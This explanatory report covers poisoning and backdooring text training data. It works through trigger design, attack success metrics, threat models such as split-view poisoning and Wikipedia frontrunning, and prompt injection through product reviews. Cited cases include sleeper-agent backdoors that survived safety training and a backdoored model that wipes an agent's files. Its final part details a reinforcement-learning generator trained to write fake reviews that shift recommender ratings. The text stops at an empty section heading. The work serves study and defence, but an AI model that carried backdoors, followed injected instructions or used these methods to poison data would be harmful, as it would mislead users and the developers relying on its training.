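# Poisoning and backdooring text data with generative models: threat models and detection

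## What fake, poisoned and backdoored text are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves, in some respect, as the attacker wants. When the model handles language, the examples are texts, such as product reviews, web pages or questions paired with answers, and another language model can write them. The *generator* is the language model that writes the manipulated text, and the *victim model* is the one whose output the attacker wants to change. Some poisoned text creates a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal.

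Fake text is a wider category than poisoned text. It misleads readers about its origin, such as who wrote it or what experience it is based on, and it may never enter a model's training data. Poisoned text can be entirely accurate. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what models do with text.

### How models use text

A *text classifier* assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a review, or spam or legitimate for an email. It converts the words into numbers and combines them using many adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the classifier's answers mostly match the labels. The classifier learns whatever patterns in the examples predict the label, including any that an attacker has planted, rather than following rules written by a person.

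A *review-based recommender* predicts how many stars a given user would give a given product. *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the prediction as a function of the user's identifier, the product's identifier, the reviews the user has written and the reviews the product has received. Most such systems use the reviews when making a prediction, so that it reflects new opinions.

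A *language model* predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it, and writes by repeating that prediction. *Perplexity* measures how poorly such a model predicts a text, so fluent text scores low. Developers train language models in stages, starting with *pretraining* on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. *Finetuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a function gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward often stands for human preference, but it can be any computable number. For example, Chiang and colleagues rewarded a review generator for shifting a recommender's ratings.

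### One review, four uses

Suppose a toaster seller has a language model write a glowing review and posts it under an invented customer's name. The review can do different kinds of damage, depending on what happens to it next.

When the intended reader is a shopper, the text is a fake review. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), defines this as a review that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". Fake reviews can be negative or positive. The guidance's examples of unlawful conduct include buying reviews that appear to be written by individual consumers but are generated by software. Fake reviews deceive a person, and no model needs to be involved after the text is written.

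The shop's recommender may also take the review as input. In an example from Chiang and colleagues, adding a fake review to a product's existing ones raises its predicted rating for one user from 4.5 to 5 stars. The change in predicted rating, averaged over users, is called the *prediction shift*. The fake review doesn't change the recommender's weights, so deleting it restores the old prediction. This is close to what security researchers call *evasion*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses that word for attacks that modify the input of an already trained model to change its prediction. The toaster seller adds a text to the input instead of rewording one, but the model is also already trained. Recommender researchers call planting fake users or reviews *shilling*, and *Shilling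 Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) gives "data poisoning" as another name for it. That name fits if the shop later retrains its recommender on the planted material, but not if the fake acts only at prediction time.

An AI shopping assistant is a third possible reader. It is a language model whose input, the *prompt*, combines the developer's instructions, the customer's request and the reviews on the page. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models do not receive instructions and data through separate channels, so an instruction hidden in a review can pass for a legitimate one. Planting such an instruction is called *prompt injection*, and it is *indirect* when the attacker puts the instruction in a web page or document that the model will later take in. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes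 how an injected instruction could make even a tool that only summarises reviews promote one product or discredit its rivals. In a simulated shop, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) attached an instruction to one randomly chosen review of a product to try to stop an assistant from buying the item that matched the customer's request. In one scenario from *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a set of tests for web-browsing assistants, the planted review is disguised as a safety alert, and the attack succeeds if the assistant itself posts a damaging review.

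The toaster review praises the product but contains no instruction. If it sways the assistant, as it might sway a shopper, that is persuasion, not prompt injection. To isolate this effect, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) audits eight language models by appending one persuasive sentence, with no command in it, to a product's description. The review influences the assistant only while it is in the prompt, whether by persuasion or by injection.

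Finally, somebody may scrape the shop's reviews into a training set for a sentiment classifier or for pretraining a language model. The fake review then helps to set the model's weights, so it can still have an effect after the shop deletes it, including on users who never saw it. Of the four uses, only this one is training-data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the exposure to scale, since developers of large models collect text from so many public sources that an attacker has many places to plant poisoned text.

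Researchers use "poisoning" loosely. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some use it only for manipulating training data, while others include attackers who run the training themselves and hand over a corrupted model. Fendley and colleagues call the second kind of attack *model poisoning*. The two kinds require quite different capabilities from an attacker.

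### Triggers, targets and labels

A *trigger* is the word, phrase, style or topic that activates a backdoor. The *target behaviour* is what the attacker wants the victim model to do when the trigger appears, such as classifying a complaint as positive or recommending a certain brand. Let *f* be a clean classifier, *g* the backdoored one, *x* any ordinary text, and *x + v* that text with the trigger *v* inserted. The attacker wants *g(x + v) = t*, where *t* is the target label, and *g(x) = f(x)* when the trigger is absent. The second condition separates a backdoor from cruder poisoning, which may make a model worse on all inputs and so is easier to notice.

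Wencong You's *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Natural Language Processing* places backdoors between evasion and ordinary poisoning. Evasion changes only the inputs to a trained model, and ordinary poisoning changes only the training data, whereas a backdoor attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later presents it in an input. But Fendley and colleagues note that an attacker can tie the behaviour to something that already occurs in ordinary inputs, such as a particular person's name. The attacker then doesn't need to supply the trigger, because innocent users set off the backdoor themselves.

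Poisoning attacks also differ in how the inserted examples are labelled. In a *dirty-label attack*, at least some of them carry a wrong label. For example, the attacker might add the trigger to a complaint and mark it positive. In a *clean-label attack*, a human reader would judge every inserted example to be correctly labelled. The attacker might add the trigger only to reviews that really are positive and rely on the model to associate the trigger with the positive label. Vassilev and colleagues observe that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but are more realistic, since an outsider who can contribute text often cannot control how others label it.

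### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a sentiment classifier on 10,000 reviews, including 100 poisoned ones planted by an attacker. Each poisoned review is a real complaint, labelled "positive", with the same bland sentence about the weather on delivery day inserted into it. The inserted sentence is the trigger, and a positive classification is the target behaviour. The *poison count* is 100, and the *poison rate*, the share of the training data that is poisoned, is 100 / 10,000, or 1%.

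The classifier learns the backdoor because the sentence reliably predicts the label. It occurs in 100 training reviews, all labelled "positive" although the rest of their text is negative. The easiest way for the classifier to fit those labels is to give the sentence more weight than the rest of the review.

To see the effect, suppose the company also had a clean classifier, trained without the poison, and put both through the same tests.

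| Test | Clean classifier | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ordinary reviews, half of them negative: correct verdicts | 1,800 (90.0%) | 1,794 (89.7%) |
| The 1,000 negative reviews among them: wrongly called positive | 100 (10.0%) | 106 (10.6%) |
| 500 other negative reviews, with the trigger added: called positive | 50 (10.0%) | 470 (94.0%) |

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs on which the victim model shows the target behaviour, here 470 / 500, or 94%. All 500 reviews were originally negative; including positive ones would have inflated the figure. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a separate measure, the label flip rate, which avoids this problem by counting only inputs from outside the target class.

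Even so, 94% overstates the trigger's effect, because a clean classifier with no backdoor also misclassified 50 of the same 500 reviews as positive. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) propose subtracting that baseline, which leaves 84 percentage points here. The correction is modest for an inserted sentence, but it can be large when the trigger is a writing style or sentence structure, since rewriting a text in an odd style may confuse a clean model too. Shen and colleagues concluded that this confusion was the main source of the high success rates reported for such attacks.

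The *false-trigger rate* is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor fires by mistake. Here it can be measured only on negative reviews, because a positive verdict on a positive review is correct. If the backdoored classifier repeats the clean one's 100 errors on the negative reviews and adds six, the rate is 6 / 1,000, or 0.6%. Some of the six may be noise, because classifiers from two training runs rarely give the same verdict on every input. A harsher test, which You attributes to Yang and colleagues, uses inputs containing a false trigger that resembles the real one. If 30 out of 200 complaints containing only half of the weather sentence came out positive, the rate on that test would be 15%. A false-trigger rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were tested.

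Ordinary test accuracy has dropped from 90.0% to 89.7%, too small a change for anyone to investigate. The 94% doesn't affect this figure because none of the 2,000 ordinary reviews contains the trigger. If two of them did by chance, and the classifier got both wrong as a result, accuracy would fall by another tenth of a point. Testing on more reviews of the same kind doesn't help. The problem is worse if the company takes its test set from the same contaminated collection, because about 20 of the 2,000 test reviews would then be poisoned complaints labelled "positive", and the backdoored classifier would be marked correct for agreeing with those labels.

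Measurements on current language models show the same pattern. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests backdoors in models that operate software tools, using 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones for each configuration. The attack success rate exceeded 94% in every configuration, while scores on MT-Bench, a common test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%. Four-word triggers were stealthier than one-word triggers, misfiring on 0.1% of ordinary queries compared with 0.8% to 1.2%. The paper calls this misfire rate the "false positive rate", a term that in detection research means the share of genuine items a detector wrongly flags.

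### From images to text

Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures of computer worms, and they credit the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts the result if it scores well enough on held-out images. A dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor and still pass that check. Their backdoored digit classifier misread nearly every digit that had a small bright mark in the corner. On clean images, it was at most 0.17 percentage points less accurate than an honestly trained one when the attack turned one chosen digit into another. A second classifier misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them.

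Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, applied the idea to text. Their attacker could add training examples but had no control over the training. They trained a classifier (an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a text word by word) on 10,000 film reviews. As in the weather example, the trigger was an unremarkable sentence, which they inserted at random positions in some negative reviews before relabelling those reviews as positive. With 100 poisoned reviews, the attack success rate was 82% for a five-word sentence and 95% for a fifteen-word one. With 50, the rates fell to 58% and 78%; with 200, both exceeded 96%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 84.4% with the longest trigger at the 1% poison rate, against 84.5% for the clean classifier. Dai and Chen give no success rate for the clean classifier on triggered reviews. Since it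 misclassified about 15% of reviews overall, perhaps it would also have labelled a similar share of the triggered negative reviews positive. The inserted sentence would still account for most of the 95%.

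## Threat models: who can insert text, where, and with what knowledge

A *threat model* states the assumptions about what an attacker wants, can reach and knows, and about what the defender can check. Dai and Chen's attacker could add labelled reviews to a training set but could not control the training, whereas the dishonest trainer in *BadNets* controlled everything until handing over the model. Comparing the two attacks' success rates makes little sense without knowing this difference. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of training-data poisoning, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. When a language model writes the poison, budget and the need for stealth also matter, because the model can produce large amounts of text cheaply, but that text may still be conspicuous.

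### The assumptions

The attacker's goal may be to make a model worse at everything, to change what it writes on one subject, or to plant a backdoor. These goals probably require very different amounts of text. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that large models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen data can cause specific mistakes. Making a chatbot useless is therefore harder than making it praise one product.

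Attackers have different degrees of *access*. An attacker with access only to text can write examples that someone else labels. A contributor who writes both the questions and the answers in a finetuning dataset controls text and labels. Control of the training process also lets an attacker decide how long the model trains and which outputs training makes more likely, and access to the weights lets them edit the finished model without using any training data. In pretraining, the label is the next word, so whoever writes a web page also supplies the labels. Almost all published attacks insert or substitute text, and Fendley and colleagues call for more work on attacks that delete it.

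Attackers also differ in *knowledge*. A *white-box* attacker knows the victim model's design and weights and can calculate how a change of wording would affect it. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A poisoner may not be able to do even that, because the victim model often doesn't exist yet when the text is inserted. They can still train a substitute on the poisoned data and measure how well the attack works. Even a single number, such as an attack success rate of 40%, is enough to serve as a reward, but it is useful only if the substitute resembles the victim. According to Fendley and colleagues, many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the poison on it in advance. That assumption is reasonable for an open model with a published recipe, but less realistic when a company keeps its recipe secret.

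The *budget* has to cover accounts, web domains, the generator's computing time and any trial training runs. An individual can afford to train a small sentiment classifier a thousand times, but not to pretrain a large language model.

How stealthy an attack must be depends on who can inspect the data or the model. Fendley and colleagues distinguish *input stealthiness* (how hard the poisoned data is to spot) from *model stealthiness* (how hard the poisoned model is to spot). They add that some researchers have used "stealthy" for other properties, such as a low poison rate or correct labels. An attacker who hands over only a finished model doesn't need inconspicuous training data, because nobody else will see it.

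A threat model should also state what the defender can see. A developer that trains its own model can inspect the training data, the weights and the outputs. A company that downloads a finished model usually has only the weights and outputs, and one that pays to use a model over the internet has only the outputs. A defender without the training data cannot use methods that search it for poisoned examples.

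### Web pages crawled for pretraining

Anyone can publish a web page, but getting it into a particular training set is harder. Carlini and colleagues noted that a large body of earlier work had assumed attackers could do this. Their own study assumed an unskilled attacker with little money and no inside information, who could change the content at a few web addresses but couldn't add addresses to a dataset or change their labels. They found two ways for such an attacker to get content into a training set.

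*Split-view poisoning* exploits the delay between when a large image dataset is compiled and when its users download the images. The maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

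To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

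The attack left the captions unchanged, so it did not poison any text. A text dataset distributed as a list of web addresses would have the same weakness, but Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, supply stored copies instead. Carlini and colleagues described an attack on Wikipedia called *frontrunning*, in which an attacker makes a malicious edit just before the site's regular snapshot. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps whatever text was there when the copying software reached the article. The software copies articles in order at a steady pace, so if it reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about five hours into the next one.

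Carlini and colleagues could predict the moment to within about an hour on average, and roughly 32% of reversions took longer than that. After allowing for edits that come too early or too late, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Across the language editions they studied, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They derived these figures from records of past edits and made no malicious edits. They acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%, although most poisoning attacks need far less.

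After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the problem, six image datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, which no longer matches if the file changes at all. The most popular download tool now has an option to check these hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although most had presumably just been resized or re-encoded. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still came without hashes.

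For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors remove vandalism. They estimated that lengthening the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl is harder to protect, because it has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to review them.

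### Instruction data, ratings and feedback

Developers finetune models on public instruction datasets, which pair tasks with good answers. An attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes experiments in which researchers manipulated the finetuning data directly. The experiments therefore test what poisoned examples do once they are in a dataset, but not whether its maintainers would accept them. Finetuning sets are also small enough for someone to read at least part of them.

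Developers of AI agents, which operate software and browse the web, also train them on records of other agents' work. An attacker can use indirect prompt injection through a web page to steer an agent while a developer is recording it, and the recording then becomes a training example. The attacker writes only the web page but influences both the task and the "correct" response in that example.

Preference ratings record which of two answers a person liked better. Developers often hire people to provide them. The realistic attackers are a hired rater, someone at the firm that employs the raters, or a contributor to a public collection of comparisons. A rater who only chooses between answers inserts no text. To plant a backdoor, they would normally also have to write or alter some of the prompts, so that the trigger is present when they choose the bad answer.

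Ordinary users have a weaker version of the same power. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, describes a hypothetical attack in which outsiders repeatedly coax a chatbot into biased answers and then give those answers a "thumbs up". If the developer trains on this feedback, the bias may gradually grow without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. The attack's success would depend on how the developer selects and weights feedback, which outsiders can't see.

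### Third-party datasets and checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights. Developers often download one and finetune it instead of pretraining their own model. Members of the public can upload checkpoints and datasets to sharing sites. Hugging Face, one of the largest of these sites, hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues.

Attackers have already uploaded malicious models. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites model files found on public sites that run harmful code as soon as someone loads them. These files are ordinary malware packaged with a model. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such malware from a backdoor in the weights, which needs no malicious program in the file. Safer file formats and scanners deal with code that runs on loading, but they don't examine the model's later behaviour.

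*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades evidence on four levels, which helps distinguish such cases. Level A is a controlled demonstration, in which researchers build the attack themselves. Level B is security-relevant behaviour in a real, unmodified system, without proof of malice. Level C is a confirmed malicious artifact or a real compromise, and level D is a hypothesis.

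Microsoft published two relevant accounts in November 2026. One, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on somebody else's machine. It covers coding agents, which write and run software, and the poison enters during *post-training*, the stages after pretraining. Microsoft labels the account as research, and its summary is about what poisoned material can do, so it should count as a warning about a capability, not as a level C incident.

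The other account concerns an attacker with access to the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could give a capable agent a hidden backdoor. The method, called Lazarus, needs no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). It therefore involves no poisoned text. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could detect the unusual edits, and *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company had not seen the technique in use.

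A real attack on Microsoft's software came to light days later. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two malicious releases of a package for building AI agents. The releases stole login credentials for cloud and software-development services whenever Python started. Nobody had tampered with training data, despite the word "poisoned" in the headline. But the attack shows that criminals can get malicious material into the channels AI developers rely on, which matters for poisoned datasets too.

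### A merchant, some activists and a vendor

Three cases test whether these assumptions are useful. In the first, the toaster seller posts fake reviews, and a developer later scrapes them for training. In the second, activists feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers in protest. In the third, one vendor supplies both a model and the data it was supposedly trained on.

| Assumption | Merchant | Activists | Vendor |
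|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sell more toasters | Make AI models less useful | Could be anything, including a backdoor |
| Access | Review text and star rating | Text on their own websites | Data, training process and weights |
| Knowledge of the victim model | None | Little | Complete |
| Need for stealth | Reviews must pass as a customer's | Text must get past filters | Model must pass the buyer's tests |
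| What the defender can see | Data, weights and outputs | Data, weights and outputs | Weights, outputs and whatever data the vendor provides |

A merchant who posts fake five-star reviews of a toaster can supply both the text and the label for a sentiment dataset, because these datasets often use the star rating as the label. The merchant wants to influence shoppers and may never have thought about a training set, so the developer ends up with distorted data even though nobody meant to distort a model. If the merchant instead floods the web with praise so that future chatbots will recommend the toaster, the same kind of text becomes a deliberate poisoning attack, and any question about toasters can serve as the trigger.

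In January 2026, Futurism described Poison Fountain, an activist project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted training data. A source told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was reporting on a growing movement and warning of collateral damage. Futurism judged that the project could "in theory" become a serious problem for the industry at a large enough scale. Reaching that scale is the main obstacle, because large models tolerate noise well.

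The protesters also give up some secrecy. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, fetches text from a poison source and serves it on extra pages. By default, it adds those pages to robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should skip, so the poison reaches only crawlers that ignore the file. A developer could also collect samples from a public poison source and look for similar text in its own data.

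Inspecting the data may achieve nothing against a malicious vendor, who could supply a clean dataset with a model trained on something else. A buyer could retrain the model from the supplied data, but they would lose much of what they hoped to save, and any poison in the dataset would remain. Even an honest vendor's model may be unsafe, since *AI Integrity* raises the possibility that an intruder trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one.

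*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, shows how a supplier's backdoored model could pass a buyer's tests. AISLE trained models to repair flaws in code. On ordinary projects the models only made repairs, but on Linux kernel code they also added a line that writes a harmless message. AISLE trained them not to add this line to code from other operating-system kernels. A buyer would notice the backdoor only by testing the model on Linux kernel code and reading the repairs closely.

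*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that signed records of where a model came from improve transparency but don't establish that the model behaves safely. Matsuoka adds that a model's developer has unusually broad power to plant a backdoor, but that demonstrations on models the researchers poisoned themselves are not evidence against any particular vendor. The buyer can still limit the damage, for example by running the model on an isolated machine, where it can't send data out by itself.

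### Four premises and their objections

The argument that backdoor poisoning with text is a serious threat has four premises: someone can insert text into the training data, the text survives filtering, it changes the model, and the attacker can later supply the trigger. A single attack has to satisfy all four. Someone who was 70% confident in each premise, and treated them as independent, would be 24% confident that all four hold. Matsuoka makes the related point that even if researchers have demonstrated each step in a chain separately, the chain remains a constructed scenario until someone observes all of it.

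Insertion has the strongest evidence from outside the laboratory. People edit Wikipedia and publish web pages every day, and Carlini and colleagues measured weaknesses in real datasets and in Wikipedia's snapshot schedule. However, they did not insert any text, and developers rarely disclose which pages end up in a training set, so an attacker may never know whether the text got in. This makes the attack unreliable, but an attacker with a cheap generator can keep trying.

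It is less certain that the text will survive filtering. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and they can search for suspicious examples. *AI Integrity* cites Draganov and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer*, whose title describes data-level defences as "insufficient". Fluent machine-written text should also get past filters for gibberish. But this evidence comes from the laboratory, where researchers choose both the poison and the filters, so it is weak evidence of how text would fare against the unpublished filters at large companies, which an attacker can't practise on.

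Many laboratory experiments show that poison changes models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of pretraining poison, which they call declaration-based and demonstration-based, and also tested lower poison rates. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted backdoors in two small coding models during post-training, including a backdoor that wipes the agent's working files. In other experiments, about 250 documents were enough to give a language model a simple backdoor.

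Critics can object that commercial models are larger and go through much more training afterwards, which might erase the effect. But *Agents of Chaos* cites studies in which backdoors persisted when developers adapted a poisoned model to new tasks, and Microsoft's February account cites Anthropic's finding that several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. However, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained the backdoors into their models. An outsider who can only publish web pages has much less control over how strongly a model learns the behaviour, so those results may overstate how long such an attacker's poison would last.

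The final premise can hold even when the trigger is a secret phrase and the victim model runs inside a company, where the attacker can't type anything into it. Agents read emails, documents and web pages written by outsiders, and Matsuoka lists all of these as possible carriers of a trigger. The person who sends the trigger need not be the one who planted the backdoor. If the trigger is ordinary text, such as the Linux code in AISLE's demonstration, nobody has to send it. Delivering text to a working agent is realistic, but the evidence that a planted backdoor responds to it comes from demonstrations. The harm also depends on what the agent has permission to do.

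A broader objection is that nobody has caught such an attack. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning in two image datasets by checking for domains that had changed both owner and content. The only match was a domain speculator showing advertisements. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of a complete attack from dormant backdoor to widespread destruction, but that standard would exclude a backdoor that quietly promoted one brand.

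The policy researcher Banerjee suggests that survivorship bias may explain why few sabotage operations are known, because victims are reluctant to publicise them and attackers have no reason to. Victims of a well-hidden backdoor may not know about it. The lack of reports is therefore a poor guide to how common attacks are, although this argument is not evidence that any have happened.

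## Training a generator with reinforcement learning to write fake reviews

Current language models write fluent product reviews without any special training. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) describes such fakes in its subtitle as "indistinguishable to humans and machines". Fluency may be all a merchant needs to mislead shoppers, but raising a recommender's predicted rating is a different problem, because the words that raise it need not be the ones that persuade a person. Chiang and colleagues built the Attack Review Generator (ARG) to find words that raise the predicted rating while still producing text that looks like a customer's review.

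The generator can't be trained in the usual way, by imitating good examples, because nobody has a collection of correct attack reviews. Genuine five-star reviews are a poor substitute. When Chiang and colleagues copied one at random and added it to the same product's reviews, the predictions of DeepCoNN, a well-known review-based recommender, shifted by an average of only 0.012 stars for musical instruments. Happy customers don't necessarily use the words to which the recommender is most sensitive.

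A second obstacle is that the attacker can't use ordinary gradient descent to train the generator on prediction shift. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect an error and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This calculation fails here for two reasons. First, the error must change smoothly with the weights, but the generator picks whole words, so a tiny change in its weights either leaves the review as it was or replaces a word. Second, the recommender is a black box, so the attacker can't calculate how its predicted ratings depend on the text. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs only a score for each finished review.

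### From an ordinary review to a reward

ARG starts from BART, a pretrained model that takes in one text and writes another. Chiang and colleagues first warm it up with supervised learning, hiding one of a product's reviews and training the model to predict it from the others. Given five reviews of a toaster, for example, it would read four and learn to write the fifth. Earlier neural review generators also learned to imitate real reviews. After three passes through the data, ARG can write a plausible review of a given product, but the review has no particular effect on the recommender. The warm-up matters because a generator that started by writing gibberish would rarely produce a review that earned a reward.

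In the reinforcement-learning stage, the generator samples a review word by word. The recommender then predicts the product's ratings again with the new review included. Chiang and colleagues add three rewards:

*R(S) = PS(S) + 1/PPL(S) + Rel(S)*

Here *S* is the generated review and *PS* is the prediction shift. *PPL* is the review's perplexity according to a small GPT-2 language model, which Chiang and colleagues finetuned on real reviews. For a review of *n* words, it is

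*PPL(S) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(word | earlier words))*

If the language model gave every word a probability of one in five, the perplexity would be 5 and the reward 0.2. *Rel* measures relevance as the average word overlap (ROUGE) between the new review and the product's existing ones. All three rewards have equal weight because Chiang and colleagues found that other weightings gave no better balance.

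The fluency reward changes little as bad text improves but rises sharply as good text improves. Cutting the perplexity from 200 to 100 adds 0.005, whereas cutting it from 6 to 5 adds 0.033. The reward also keeps rising when a review becomes more predictable than a human one. Genuine office-product reviews had an average perplexity of 5.67, so a bland review with a perplexity below 5 gets a higher reward than a typical customer's review would.

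### The policy gradient

Let *p(S)* be the probability that the generator writes review *S*. Training should maximise the expected reward, summed over every review that the generator could write:

*J = Σ p(S) R(S)*

Changing the generator's weights changes the probabilities but not the reward that a given review earns. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to those weights,

*∇J = Σ R(S) ∇p(S)*

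There are far too many possible reviews to compute this sum. However, the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives *∇p(S) = p(S) ∇log p(S)*, which turns the sum into an average over the generator's own output:

*∇J = E[R(S) ∇log p(S)]*

Training can estimate the average reward from sampled reviews. The generator writes some reviews, the recommender and the language model score them, and training makes each review more likely in proportion to its reward. This uses only the reward's numerical value, so it doesn't require differentiating the recommender.

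The estimate is noisy. If all rewards are positive, every sampled review gets a push upwards, and only the differences between pushes carry information. Subtracting a baseline *b* from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average, because *E[b ∇log p(S)] = b Σ ∇p(S) = b ∇1 = 0* (the probabilities always add up to 1). ARG uses the *self-critical* baseline, which is the reward of the review *G* that the generator writes when it takes the most likely word at every step. The update then follows

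*(R(S) − R(G)) ∇log p(S)*

Training makes a sampled review more likely if it earns a higher reward than the generator's default attempt, and less likely if it earns a lower one. Since *log p(S)* is a sum over the words, the difference in reward multiplies every word's contribution equally, including words that had no effect on the rating. Training therefore needs many samples to separate the useful words from those that merely appeared beside them.

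Chiang and colleagues added another term to the loss to make the reviews mention specific product details. A separate model finds 15 recurring topics in each dataset, such as sound quality or price, and estimates the mix of topics in any review. The added term is the sum of the absolute differences between the topic mixes of the generated review and the most similar existing one. If the existing review were 60% about sound and 40% about price, and the generated one were 90% about sound and 10% about price, the term would be 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. This term and the reinforcement-learning loss each count for half of the total.

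### One product, several rewards

Chiang and colleagues show reviews of the same office product, a presentation book, written by generators trained with different rewards against DeepCoNN. The last two columns below show calculations added for this report.

| Review | Prediction shift | Perplexity | 1 / perplexity | Shift + 1 / perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied five-star review | 0.009 | 6.43 | 0.156 | 0.165 |
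| Shift reward only | 0.531 | 206.4 | 0.005 | 0.536 |
| Shift and fluency | 0.398 | 4.98 | 0.201 | 0.599 |
| Shift, fluency and relevance | 0.240 | 6.92 | 0.145 | 0.385 |
| All three, plus product details | 0.239 | 7.12 | 0.140 | 0.379 |

With the shift reward alone, the generator produces a string of praise words, mostly "great", rather than sentences. This raises the predicted rating by more than half a star, but any reader would know something was wrong. Adding the fluency reward produces a readable review, which says the product is great, the price was good and it arrived in perfect condition. The shift is 0.133 lower than for the string of praise words, but the inverse perplexity is 0.196 higher, so the combined reward is 0.063 higher.

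Suppose a generator can write only these two reviews, and a single adjustable weight controls the odds. It writes the repetitive one 60% of the time and the readable one 40% of the time. The repetitive review is the default attempt. When the generator samples the readable one, the difference in reward is +0.063, and an update with a learning rate of 1 raises its probability from 40% to 40.9%. If prediction shift were the only reward, the difference would be −0.133, and the same sample would lower the probability to 38.1%. Over thousands of samples, the generator learns to write readable sentences with the combined reward, but incoherent text with prediction shift alone.

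The readable review could describe almost any product, and a shop would soon notice the same text under hundreds of items. The relevance reward makes the generator call the product a file folder. The product-detail term adds that it is sturdy and holds prints for shows, a phrase copied from an existing review. With these rewards added, the shift falls to 0.239, less than half the shift from the praise words.

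The averages don't quite show that realism requires that fall in shift. For musical instruments, the generator trained on shift and fluency had a mean shift of 0.619, a mean perplexity of 6.87 and a relevance of 0.198. Adding the shift, the inverse of the perplexity and the relevance gives a combined reward of about 0.96. The generator trained on all three rewards had 0.391, 8.32 and 0.253, or about 0.76, so it did worse on its own objective than a generator trained without the relevance reward. (The sums are approximate because they invert the average perplexity instead of averaging the inverses.) Perhaps training stopped too early or settled on a mediocre solution. A better-trained generator might lose less of the shift than these figures suggest.

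### Tests on three recommenders

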